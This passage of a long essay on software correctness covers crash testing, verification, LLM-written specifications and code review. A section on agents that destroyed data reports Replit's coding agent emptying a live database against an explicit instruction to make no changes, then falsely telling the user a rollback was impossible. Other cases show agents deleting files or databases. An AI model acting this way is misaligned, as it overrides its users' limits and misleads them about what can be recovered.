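Reinforcing each step separately is difficult because ruling out software mistakes means writing correct programs, and the programmer who wrote the copying program didn't write most of the software involved. Saltzer and colleagues suggest storing a checksum with the file. After the transfer, B reads its copy back from the disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A. If the two checksums differ, the program starts over.

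A network that never makes errors would remove only one of the five dangers, so the copying program would still need its own check. With that check, the program does not need a perfect network. The general claim is that some functions can be implemented completely and correctly "only with the knowledge and help of the application" at the two ends.

One network at MIT verified a checksum on every hop between gateways, the computers that connected its parts, but this did not protect data inside a gateway. Programmers wrongly assumed that the checksums made transmission reliable. One gateway began swapping two neighboring bytes about once in every million bytes it handled, and over time it damaged many of an operating system's source files. The owners had to compare the files by hand with old printed listings.

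Saltzer and colleagues argue that the lower levels should still be reasonably reliable. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, a file of 100 packets arrives intact about 37% of the time, so the program needs about three attempts on average. A file of 1,000 packets would need more than 20,000. Reliable lower levels make the transfer fast enough to use, but the program still has to check the file at the end.

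The fsync failures add a complication that isn't in the 1984 example. After a failed write on ext4, B could read the file back from memory and find the right checksum while its disk still held the old data. An end-to-end check therefore has to read the file from the disk.

The argument applies well to sandboxes, which are a shared, low-level mechanism that handles files and connections. Only the application can determine what the balances should be. The 1984 paper's discussion of encryption offers a close parallel. A network that automatically encrypts everything can stop a misbehaving program from leaking readable data, but the application itself must still check that a message is authentic. Saltzer and colleagues call these two uses of encryption complementary and say that neither mechanism can fully meet both requirements.

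Copying a file is unusually easy to check, however, because the original is available for comparison. The bill splitter computes new balances, so there is no original to compare them with.

### Certified transactions

Businesses had methods for dealing with this problem long before computers. David Clark, who co-wrote the end-to-end paper, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned those methods into a security policy in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They observed that most discussion of computer security was about preventing disclosure, which mattered most to the military. Businesses were mainly concerned with preventing anyone from falsifying or ruining their records.

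Ordinary access control can let a bank clerk write to the accounts file, but the clerk can then write anything to it. Clark and Wilson's policy instead lets people change important data only through well-formed transactions, which are programs that take the data from one valid state to another. A separate procedure checks that the data are valid at a given moment, for instance that the books balance. If the data pass that check once and then change only through well-formed transactions, they stay valid.

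Under the policy, the computer enforces a list of which user may run which transaction on which data, and it blocks every other way of changing the data. But the computer can't establish that a transaction is well formed, because that depends on what the data mean. A person has to examine the program and certify it, and that person isn't allowed to run it.

If "valid" meant only that the balances add up to zero, the splitter that erased Ben's debt would count as well formed. Clark and Wilson also wanted the records to match the outside world, so they relied on separation of duties. In a company, different people order goods, confirm the delivery and approve the payment, so a false entry requires several mistakes or a conspiracy. The system also logs every transaction so that an auditor can reconstruct what happened.

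The paper attracted enough attention that the US standards institute held a workshop on it that October. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarizes the proposal as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

The bill splitter's sandbox can handle the enforcement half of this policy by preventing any other program from writing to the balance file. Someone still has to certify the splitter, and under Clark and Wilson's rules that should not be the language model that wrote it.

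### Testing storage code with simulated crashes

Certifying code that must survive crashes is difficult because mistakes in it do no harm until the power fails at the wrong moment. *All file systems are not created equal* (muratbuffalo, 2015), a blog post about the research tool ALICE, reports that the tool found 60 crash vulnerabilities in 11 applications. In 25 cases the application became inaccessible, in 12 it lost data it had guaranteed to keep, and in 5 it failed silently.

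File systems can also lose data in a crash. Mohan and colleagues found that only 26 of the 482 tests in the standard collection for Linux file systems concerned crashes, and developers had mostly written those after a user reported a loss. They also studied 26 crash bugs reported over five years, 24 of which took no more than three main operations on a nearly empty disk to reproduce. All the bugs appeared after a call such as fsync, because the file system doesn't guarantee that data will survive a crash until such a call is made.

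This suggested that a computer could try every short sequence of operations. A program called ACE generates the sequences, with fsync calls at various points, and a second program, CrashMonkey, tests each of them in three steps:

1. It runs the sequence and records every request to the disk. After each fsync or similar call, it also saves a reference copy of the disk, made by shutting the file system down properly.
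2. It replays the recorded requests up to that call and stops, which leaves the disk as a power cut would.
3. It starts the file system, lets it recover, and compares the files that should have survived with the reference copy.

CrashMonkey ran 3.37 million sequences in two days on 65 machines. It reproduced 24 of the 26 known bugs and found 10 new ones in btrfs and F2FS, seven of which had existed since 2014. Programs often save a file safely by writing the new version under another name and then renaming it over the old one. One of the new bugs could make btrfs lose both versions if a crash came at the wrong time. It appeared only if a program had called fsync on an unrelated file in the same folder, which a human tester would be unlikely to try.

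CrashMonkey doesn't simulate a crash in the middle of an operation or reorder the disk's writes, so it relies on the basic mechanism, such as the log, being sound. Its reference copy also comes from the file system under test, so if that file system stored the wrong data even without a crash, both copies would be wrong in the same way. A later study of file systems for persistent memory, *Finding and Analyzing Crash-Consistency Bugs* (2022), supports the decision to look beyond the basic mechanism. Many of the bugs it collected were logic or design errors in performance optimizations, rather than the missing flush instructions that most tools look for.

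#### ShardStore and reference models

Amazon had to test ShardStore, a storage program, while a team of engineers kept changing it. ShardStore runs on the machines that hold data for S3, Amazon's cloud storage service. For each part of ShardStore, the engineers wrote a reference model, a much simpler program that should give the same answers. For example, the reference model for an elaborate index on disk can be a simple table in memory. Bornholt and colleagues describe this approach in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3* (2021).

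The tests run long random sequences of operations on both programs and compare the results. Some sequences include crashes. After a crash, the model must allow for the loss of recent data that ShardStore had not yet reported as saved, but anything ShardStore had reported as saved must still be there. Bornholt and colleagues say the method kept 16 problems out of production, including subtle errors in crash handling. They don't claim to have proved ShardStore correct. Unlike CrashMonkey, however, their method includes a reference model that independently defines which values the program should return.

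#### Jepsen's tests of distributed databases

Databases that keep copies of data on several machines can fail in other ways too. Jepsen, a testing firm run by the engineer Kyle Kingsbury, tests these databases by running many operations at once, usually while cutting network links or killing machines. It then checks whether the recorded answers fit the guarantees the vendor advertises.

Jepsen's December 2025 report on NATS, a messaging system that can also store messages, found that by default NATS confirmed each message immediately but called fsync only every two minutes. A program should wait for fsync to finish before it reports that data are saved. If several machines lost power together, messages that NATS had already confirmed could disappear. Users can choose a safer but slower setting.

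An April 2025 report on Amazon's hosted version of PostgreSQL found an error that could occur without a crash. In clusters spread over several data centers, one reader could see Ana's payment but not Ben's while another saw Ben's but not Ana's. Both payments were on disk, but a program that computed new balances from what either reader saw could store wrong ones.

### Proofs that cover crashes

Tests can try only some of the possible crashes, so several groups have tried to prove that no crash does damage. *Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System* (Chen, Ziegler and colleagues, 2015) presents FSCQ, the first file system with a machine-checked proof that it meets a specification covering crashes. In an ordinary program proof, each procedure has a condition that must hold when it starts and one that will hold when it finishes. Chen and colleagues added a third, which describes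 every state the disk could be in after a crash during the procedure.

For the coffee fund, this condition would permit the old balances, or any mixture of old and new balances if the log record is complete. It would not permit 150 and 100 with an empty log. The recovery procedure needs its own proof that it turns every permitted state into a correct one, even if it crashes and restarts. Chen and colleagues prove that the FSCQ file system recovers without losing data after any sequence of crashes and reboots. The specifications and proofs took them considerably more work than the file system itself, though a few researchers could manage it.

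Three years later CrashMonkey found a bug in FSCQ. A program could save a file, call fdatasync (a close relative of fsync), and still lose the data in a crash. A test sequence with a single main operation was enough to expose the bug. Mohan and colleagues traced it to an optimization in the code that connects FSCQ, a Haskell program, to libraries written in C. The proof was correct but did not cover that code. FSCQ's developers fixed the bug.

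FSCQ's method needs a special logic for crashes, which most verification tools don't have. *PoWER Never Corrupts* (LeBlanc et al., 2025) avoids this by attaching a condition to the operation that writes to storage. For each write, the programmer must prove that recovery will produce an acceptable state no matter which part of the write reaches the disk before a crash. If a write could leave 150 and 100 with no log record, the program would fail verification at that line. Existing tools can handle this because it is an ordinary condition on an ordinary procedure. LeBlanc and colleagues built one storage system with the verifier Verus and another with Dafny.

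Their work also covers data that changes on the disk by itself. The proofs treat data read from storage as possibly corrupt until the program verifies a checksum. This guarantees that the program will detect corruption, assuming that corrupt data is sufficiently unlikely to match its checksum.

For the bill splitter, a proof of this kind would show that the balance file always recovers to the last balances the program saved, whether or not those balances were correct.

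### Data that agents destroyed with permission

AI agents have destroyed data through operations that worked as designed. Most known cases come from users who described their losses publicly. These reports show how such losses happen, but they don't establish whether agents lose more data than people do, because nobody has a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it ran a command that emptied the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

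That tighter policy would have prevented this loss. Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent still had access to the database.

A loss from the same month looks more like the fsync failures. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. By his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, and the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. When the destination folder doesn't exist, the Windows move command renames the file to the folder's name. Each file therefore replaced the one before it, and only the last survived. The agent had permission for every move, but it relied on a command without checking its result, much as Redis did with fsync.

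In early 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, lost its live database while using Claude Code to manage his cloud servers. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a file listing the ones it controls. According to Grigorev, the agent was supposed to remove some duplicates, but the file it used listed the live system. The command to delete everything on the list worked as designed, removing two and a half years of course submissions along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a remaining copy and restored the data about a day later.

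Press reports linked outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026 to code changes made with AI assistance. Amazon disputed this, saying that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, the company said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

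## How to state what a program should do

People can judge whether a program is correct only by comparing it with a standard from outside its code, because every program does what its code specifies. For example, the command that deleted Grigorev's live database was a mistake only because he wanted something else.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, give an example of a specification written from the code alone. A programming-contest problem describes a shape that starts as one cell on a grid and, at each step, gains every cell that shares a side with it. A correct program computes the number of cells at stage n as 2n(n−1)+1. They showed only this program to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and asked for a specification. The model wrote that the result must equal 2n(n−1)+1, and Frama-C, a verifier for C programs, immediately proved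 that it does. But this proof shows only that the program computes its own formula. If the programmer had typed a plus sign instead of the minus, a specification copied from the code would have contained the same error, and the proof would have succeeded just as easily.

When GPT-5.5 was also given the problem statement, it wrote a specification that builds up the count stage by stage. This specification is closer to the stated problem, but Frama-C couldn't prove that it agrees with the formula.

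### Two gaps

One gap lies between the program and its specification, and another between the specification and what people want. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, describe both in terms of sets. Write W for the set of all pairs (x, y) such that people would accept output y for input x, and S for the set of pairs that the specification accepts. A proof about a program p establishes that

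(x, p(x)) ∈ S for every input x that the specification covers.

The proof shows that, for every input the specification covers, the program's input and output form a pair in S, the set of pairs the specification accepts. People want the pair to be in W, the set of pairs they consider correct, for every input they care about. This follows from the proof if the specification covers all of those inputs and accepts no pair outside W.

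Proof can close the first gap completely, at least for an idealized program and computer, but not the second, because W exists only in people's heads. Writing W down in logic would produce another specification, which might also fail to match what people want. Proving that two specifications agree can still help, especially if one is much easier to read.

A specification that is too loose lets a wrong program pass. One that is too strict about the output makes a correct program fail, which is annoying but at least visible. A specification can also leave out inputs that people care about, and then the proof doesn't cover them.

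### Specifying the bill splitter

Suppose the three friends had asked only that the shares be whole numbers of cents that add up to the bill. For the restaurant bill of 10,000 cents, a program could meet that requirement by charging Ana everything and the others nothing. It could also charge Ben a million cents and pay Ana 990,000.

The requirement that no two shares differ by more than one cent rules out both. For a given bill, it also determines how many people pay each amount. Whole numbers that differ by at most one can take only two neighboring values, q and q+1. If r of the n members pay q+1, and r is less than n, the bill equals nq + r. This is division with remainder, so only one q and one r are possible. For 10,000 cents and three people, q is 3,333 and r is 1, so exactly one person pays 3,334.

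Logic doesn't determine who pays the extra cent. The friends could pick the first name on the list, but after 300 such bills Ana would have paid 300 cents more than each of the others. They could charge the extra cent to whoever paid the bill, but that rule fails if someone outside the group pays. Taking turns is fairer, but then the program has to store whose turn it is. They could also decide that it doesn't matter, in which case a program that always picks Carla is correct.

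Now suppose the restaurant refunds Ana 1,000 cents for a dish that never arrived, and she records the refund as a bill of −1,000. The same division gives two shares of −333 and one of −334, so someone gets an extra cent back. Say that Ana covered the extra cent for the dinner:

| | Share of the dinner | Refund, extra cent to Ana | Net cost | Refund, extra cent to Ben | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
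| Ana | 3,334 | −334 | 3,000 | −333 | 3,001 |
| Ben | 3,333 | −333 | 3,000 | −334 | 2,999 |
| Carla | 3,333 | −333 | 3,000 | −333 | 3,000 |

If the refund counts as a separate bill, both versions meet the specification. But in the second, Ana pays two cents more than Ben for the same dinner. The specification forbids that for shares "of the same bill", and only the friends can say whether a dinner and its refund are the same bill. If they say yes, it follows that the dinner cost 9,000 cents after the refund, so everyone's share is 3,000 and Ana must get the extra cent. The program must also keep track of which bill each refund belongs to.

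Finally, someone might enter a bill before adding any members. There are then no shares, and their sum is zero, so no program can make them add up to 10,000. An attempt to prove the program correct would expose this contradiction. The usual fix is a precondition, a statement of which inputs the specification covers, such as "the group has at least one member". The precondition removes the contradiction, but it also allows a program to erase the balance file whenever the group is empty. If the friends want an error message and unchanged balances in that case, the specification has to require them.

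### The test oracle problem

Testing still requires these decisions. A tester can run the splitter on thousands of bills, but needs a way to decide whether each output is right, which software engineers call a test oracle. A person can check a dinner bill by hand, but many programs have no convenient oracle because people wrote them to get answers they didn't have.

A second program can be used to check the first one's outputs if the two are unlikely to make the same errors, as with Amazon's reference models for ShardStore. Tests are a weaker check if one language model writes both the program and the expected outputs. If the model writes a program that wrongly treats a refund as a separate bill, the expected outputs will probably contain the same error, so the tests won't catch it.

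Even a more powerful method of checking needs someone to state what the program should do. Computer Things distinguishes a specification from the ways to verify it, using the example of a function that returns the largest number in a set. Tests, types and theorem provers can all check this function, but each needs a statement of what "largest" requires. Types usually cover only a small part of it. They can easily express that the function returns a number, but most type systems struggle to express that the number belongs to the set.

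### Formalizing intent

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) of Microsoft Research argues that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". He wants researchers to concentrate on translating what users mean into specifications that a computer can check, which he thinks matters more for reliability than making models better at writing code.

One of his examples is the request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. Some people mean [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, while others mean [1, 3, 4], without any number that appeared twice. A model will write code for one of these, and the code will look fine either way.

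The weakest specifications in Lahiri's proposal are single tests, each with an input and its expected output. Conditions that the computer checks while the program runs are stronger, and logical statements that a verifier proves for all inputs are stronger still. The strongest specifications are written in a specialized language and are so complete that software can generate the program from them. The 3DGen system has produced verified code this way for reading 20 standard network formats.

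The tool TiCoder works at the weak end. It has a model write several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user about those inputs. For "find the shared elements of two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the candidates that keep repeated elements. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40% without TiCoder to 84% with it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, and Lahiri helped develop the tool.

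TiCoder would probably ask the friends who pays the extra cent, because different candidates are likely to assign it to different people. It would miss the refund question if every candidate treated refunds as separate bills. Lahiri acknowledges that generating enough candidates also becomes expensive for large programs.

#### Checking the specification itself

A candidate specification should accept correct behavior and reject incorrect behavior. Lahiri describes a way to test both before anyone writes the program. The tester takes inputs with known correct outputs and checks that the specification accepts them. The tester then alters the outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects.

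This method exposed a mistake in a specification that GPT-4 had written for the shared elements of lists a and b. Leaving aside a condition about repeats, it required that

x ∈ result ⇒ x ∈ a and x ∈ b.

An empty result always satisfies this specification, even if the lists share every element, yet expert reviewers had labeled the specification strong. The implication must hold in both directions, so that every shared element also appears in the result.

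Agarwal and colleagues test inputs as well as outputs. They illustrate this with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list. Each of four faulty specifications fails a different kind of test:

- One insists that the list contain no repeated numbers, so it rejects a valid input.
- One forgets to require a sorted list, so it accepts an invalid input.
- One doesn't allow the answer "not found", so it rejects a correct output.
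- One allows any position where the number occurs, so it accepts an incorrect output.

Terminology varies between papers. Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it accepts all valid behavior and "complete" if it rejects all invalid behavior, while Agarwal and colleagues reverse the two meanings. *CodeSpecBench* (2026) uses "correctness" for accepting valid behavior and "completeness" for rejecting invalid behavior.

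### Specifications that language models write

Agarwal and colleagues built 581 specification-writing tasks from problems on Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Contestants try to break each other's solutions with awkward inputs, which make good tests. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed every test on 77.8% of the tasks. Two other leading models did so on 51% and 58%, and three open models on between 21% and 26%. Better models than these six may now be available.

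GPT-5.3-Codex scored 58%, but would have scored 77% without the tests that a specification should reject. Of 187 problems where its specification was wrong, the model still solved 153 in ordinary Python. It also did not reliably catch errors in its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 faulty ones.

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores, between 1% and 28%. The paper's method requires a model to prove in Rocq (formerly Coq) that a specification accepts each correct test case. Even for 164 specifications written by experts, the best model completed all the proofs for only 50, or 30%. A score of 28% is therefore weak evidence of how good the specifications were.

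*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested language models on TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave over time. With the best of four prompting strategies, 8.6% of runs passed an automatic check. The other three strategies scored zero because of errors such as missing modules and conflicting directories, so those scores may not show how well the models can write specifications.

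Wang and colleagues asked three models to write specifications for 903 incorrect human-written programs. The models saw each program and its problem statement but were not told about the error. Because the programs are wrong, checking them against a specification faithful to the problem statement should make verification fail. Only about a quarter of the programs got a specification that Frama-C could read and that the researchers' tests classified as faithful.

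GPT-5.5's specifications let 33 of the 903 wrong programs pass verification. In 27 of those cases the specification repeated the program's mistake, and in the other six it was too weak to catch the mistake. These results may understate what the model can do, because Wang and colleagues turned off its thinking mode and couldn't classify 303 of its specifications, some of which may have been right.

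The wording of the request matters too. VeriFast is a verifier that can prove properties of C programs that rearrange data in memory. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave 303 C functions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each function came in three versions, one with its intended behavior in English and two with formal conditions. VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the 2,727 results. These are older models, so that figure is out of date.

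The finding about English is likely to last longer. When the models started from formal conditions, their final conditions were at least as strong as the intended ones in 97% of cases, compared with 83% when they started from English. Of 116 weakened specifications, 114 came from English. Pairs of researchers independently checked whether the specifications matched the descriptions. They disagreed in more than 275 of the 909 English cases, mostly because the English was ambiguous.

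### Proofs that establish very little

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examine what it means to report that a verifier accepted some percentage of AI-written programs. They distinguish three "failure surfaces":

- **A:** The verifier rejects the proof.
- **B:** The verifier accepts the proof, but the proven statement doesn't refer to the specification.
- **C:** The proven statement refers to the specification, but the specification doesn't capture what people wanted.

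They illustrate B and C with a program that should return the largest number in a list. It is written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, where programmers state what a result must satisfy after the keyword "ensures". If the programmer leaves that clause out, Dafny still checks, for instance, that the program terminates, but it has no statement about the result to prove. This is a failure on surface B. In the surface C example, the clause refers to a condition named MaxCorrect, which accepts any number that isn't negative, so the program can return 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] and pass.

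To measure surface B, they wrote a simple check that looks for an "ensures" clause naming something defined in the specification. They applied it to a published method in which a model writes Dafny code and a tool translates it into Python. They ran the method with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short problems, with ten attempts at each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no "ensures" clause, and only 1.9% passed the check. On two other problem sets, 2.7% and 2.3% of accepted programs passed.

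The likely reason is that the example in the prompt has no such clause either. It lists expected outputs in statements that Dafny assumes during the proof and tests only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the metric rather than the method. Of all attempts, 92.6% passed HumanEval's ordinary tests, so most of the programs were fine, but the proofs gave little evidence of that.

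The check rejects a meaningful condition that a programmer writes directly into the clause and accepts a named condition that is always true, so the 1.9% is not the share of meaningful proofs. The 94.7% is stronger evidence, because a proof can't establish anything specific about a result if nobody stated a condition on that result.

For surface C, they used their own system, which enforces the check. Of the programs that the system fully verified and translated into Rust, 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one problem set and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on another. Some of these failures may come from the translation or from faulty tests instead of bad specifications. A program can also pass its tests despite a bad specification. Of the 1,316 verified programs in the second set that passed, only 535 also passed a series of checks that included testing the specification on correct and incorrect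 outputs. All these results come from one model.

### Is a detailed specification just another program?

If a specification has to settle every cent and every refund, writing it may be as much work as writing the program. Haskell for all's post *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) makes this objection in its title and criticizes people who claim that agents can generate code purely from specification documents. *The Specification Spectrum* adds that for a messy real-world application, a full formal specification is often longer and harder to write than the application.

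A specification can be much shorter than the program it describes. For example, a sorting program is correct if its output is in order and contains exactly the same items as the input, each the same number of times. That is the whole specification, but a fast sorting program can take hundreds of lines. *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL* explains that a specification describes what people want and leaves out how to achieve it, while much of the complexity in real code comes from making it fast. The same specification applies to every sorting method, so a programmer can switch methods without changing it.

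Even a short specification is easy to get wrong. *The Specification Spectrum* includes a sample test for sorting that checks only whether the output is in order, so a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

Line counts can make specifications look longer than they are. The verified C programs that Fan and colleagues collected average 43 lines of code and 81 lines of specification, but many of those 81 lines are hints that help VeriFast find the proof, and VeriFast checks them itself. One function, which adds an item to the end of a linked list, has 16 lines of code and 34 lines of such hints. Its actual requirements take up two lines, plus the definitions they use. Given a list without loops, the function must return a list without loops. This specification is short partly because it doesn't require the function to add the item, so a function that returned the list unchanged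 would meet it.

The objection is much stronger for the bill splitter. Its arithmetic is simple, and once the friends have added rules for the extra cent, refunds and empty groups, the specification may well be as long as the code. Writing it still helps, because they can argue about whether a refund belongs to the original bill without reading any code, and if a model later rewrites the program, the new version has to follow the same rules.

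They also don't have to specify everything. Panchekha, who works on formal specifications of web page layouts, points out that most programs have many specifications at different levels rather than one for the whole program. The friends could state the rules for money precisely and judge the look of the screen by eye.

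## What review and testing can show about AI-written programs

After the three friends agree on a specification, they still have to check whether the program meets it. Most software teams read the code and run it on examples. Either method can prove a program wrong, but finding no errors is only evidence that the program is right. The strength of that evidence depends on who chose the inputs, how the outputs were judged, and whether the author of the code could see the tests.

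### Human review

In a code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the program. A reviewer of the bill splitter might notice that one line replaces the old balance instead of adding to it. A reviewer can also ask what happens to refunds, even if nobody has written a test or requirement about them.

Reviewers can also judge a program's design, which tests mostly can't. After Claude wrote a C compiler in February 2026, the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code. According to Willison's (2026) notes on the review, Lattner argued that design and stewardship matter more as AI automates implementation.

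Careful reading takes time, however, and AI produces code faster than people can read it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer had set the goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with AI. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes. Their number had grown to 3.1 times the early-2025 level while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

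| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Reversals of earlier changes made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but a gradual decline is still possible.

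Reviewers don't seem to have checked AI-written code less carefully than other code. Among changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments. The decline in review probably came from the volume of changes and the company's decision to approve some automatically.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a smaller difference in human review in public AI projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the typical rate for AI-written ones was 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

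#### AI reviewers

A second language model can do some of the code review. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, and in May 2026 its creator had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one instance of Claude wrote each piece of code and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case the new code gave a library a block of memory to close later but released the memory immediately, so the library would have kept using memory that no longer belonged to it. A reviewer caught the mistake, although the code compiled and looked plausible.

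The reviewers missed other bugs. Programmers use assertions to check conditions they expect to be true. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always evaluates the expression inside it. In Rust, the compiler removes `debug_assert!` and everything inside it from the release version, which is the one users receive. One of Bun's assertions contained a call that added a file to the list for refreshing web pages during development. After the translation from Zig to Rust, the release version never made that call. The bug was easy to miss because the two lines looked equivalent and the debug version still worked.

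### Example tests

An example test runs the program on one input and compares the output with an answer worked out beforehand. Suppose the friends test the bill splitter that drops the remainder. They choose bills of 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 cents because those are easy to divide by three. The program passes all three tests because none of these bills leaves a remainder.

It passes every test with a total divisible by three and fails every other one. It therefore fails on about two thirds of random totals, and the chance that it survives ten of them is

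(1/3)¹⁰ = 1/59,049, or about 0.002%.

Testing with ten random bills would almost certainly have exposed the fault that the round numbers missed. The friends can check that the shares add up to each bill without working out the ten answers by hand.

Testing with more random bills won't necessarily catch the bug that erased Ben's debt. If every test starts with an empty balance file, overwriting a zero balance gives the same result as adding to it, so the program would pass any number of these tests. A test that records two bills in a row and checks the final balances would expose the bug.

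Example tests are still worth having. They take little effort to write, are easy to read, and record decisions that nobody could derive from a general rule, such as who pays the extra cent. They also keep old mistakes from returning if someone runs them after every change.

### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, the tester writes a general condition and a recipe for generating inputs, and a tool searches for an input that breaks the condition. The method became popular through QuickCheck, a tool for the language Haskell. A test of the bill splitter could work like this:

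1. Generate a group of up to ten members, old balances that add up to zero, and a bill.
2. Run the program.
3. Check that the shares and the new balances meet the three requirements of the specification.

This test catches both faulty versions almost immediately. It catches the second because the generated groups already have debts. Most tools then simplify the failing input. For the dropped-remainder bug, the tool would probably reduce it to two members and a one-cent bill, which the program charges to nobody.

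A property can be useful even if it doesn't determine the right answer. For example, a full refund should return every balance to what it was before the bill. A test of this property would fail if Ana paid the extra cent and Ben got it back, so it would show the friends that their refund rules are incomplete.

#### Inputs that the generator never produces

Suppose the program stores the bill in cents as a signed 32-bit number. The largest value that fits is 2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647. On most computers, a bill one cent larger turns into −2,147,483,648, an error called overflow. If the test generator stops at a million cents, no number of tests will find this fault.

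The friends may not care, because none of their dinners will cost 21 million dollars. But 2³¹ hundredths of an Indonesian rupiah is only about 21.5 million rupiah, somewhat over a thousand US dollars. If they rent a holiday villa in Bali, the same program could count Ana's payment as money she owes.

Raising the limit to 2³² would expose the overflow in about half of all tests, but a generator that picks evenly from four billion values will hardly ever pick zero. Good tools therefore mix in small and extreme values.

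#### Letting an agent choose the properties

Programmers use property-based tests less than example tests, largely because good properties are hard to think of. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 find properties and write the tests for 100 popular Python packages. The agent read the code and documentation to find properties the code was meant to have, wrote tests for them, and examined the failures, reporting only those it considered real bugs.

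One property was that a function for splitting a dictionary, a table of named values, into chunks should produce chunks that recombine into the original. The function instead returned the first chunk repeatedly. Another property was that a random-number function in NumPy, a numerical library with hundreds of millions of downloads a month, should never return a negative number, but it occasionally did. The maintainers of both packages accepted corrections.

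The agent produced 984 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of them, drawn at random from the top 80% as ranked by an automatic score. They judged that 56% described valid bugs, with a margin of error from 42% to 70%, and that 32% were worth reporting to the maintainers. The two reviewers agreed only modestly before they discussed the cases. Of the 21 reports with the highest possible score, 18 (86%) were valid.

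Each report cost $5.56 in model fees. Maaz and colleagues calculate a cost of about $10 per valid bug, and the same calculation gives about $17 per bug worth reporting. The figures for the whole set are probably a little higher, because the sample left out the worst-scoring fifth. Newer models may well do better.

Some of the false alarms arose because the agent didn't know what the programmers had intended. In one case, it tested whether a function that computes the date of Easter always returns a Sunday, and found years in which it didn't. The maintainers explained that this was intended and came from a difference between calendars. An agent that infers a program's purpose from its names and documentation can't always tell a mistake from an unusual but deliberate choice.

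### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on enormous numbers of generated or altered inputs and watching for crashes and memory errors. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches. If a slightly changed input reaches a new part, the fuzzer keeps that input and makes further changes to it.

Saving inputs that get further into a program helps a fuzzer find code that runs only in special cases. Suppose the bill splitter reads entries as text and treats those beginning with "REFUND" differently. Six random capital letters spell that word about once in 309 million attempts (26⁶). If the program compares one letter at a time, however, each correct letter makes it run one step further, and the fuzzer can save that input and build on it. Changing one of the six letters at random gets the next letter right about once in 156 tries, so finding the whole word takes fewer than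 a thousand tries on average.

Bun's developers fuzz its parsers, the parts that read structured text such as program code and configuration files. Sumner reports that since the translation to Rust, the fuzzer has run the parsers 100 billion times, leading to around 15 proposed fixes. Claude writes the fixes and people review them. Fuzzing suits parsers because a parser should never crash, whatever text it gets, so any crash is a bug and the fuzzer doesn't need to determine the right output.

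The version of the bill splitter that drops the remainder never crashes, so a fuzzer won't report the bug unless the tester adds a check that the shares add up to the bill. With that check, fuzzing becomes a form of property-based testing with a better search for inputs.

### Comparison with a reference program

If another program does the same job, a tester can run both on the same inputs and look for differences, as Amazon's engineers did with the simple models for ShardStore. A reference program for the bill splitter could charge each member one cent in turn until the charges add up to the bill. That takes 10,000 steps for the restaurant bill, but it is hard to get wrong. Both programs need the same rule for the extra cent, or the tester will see differences that the specification allows.

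#### Claude's C compiler

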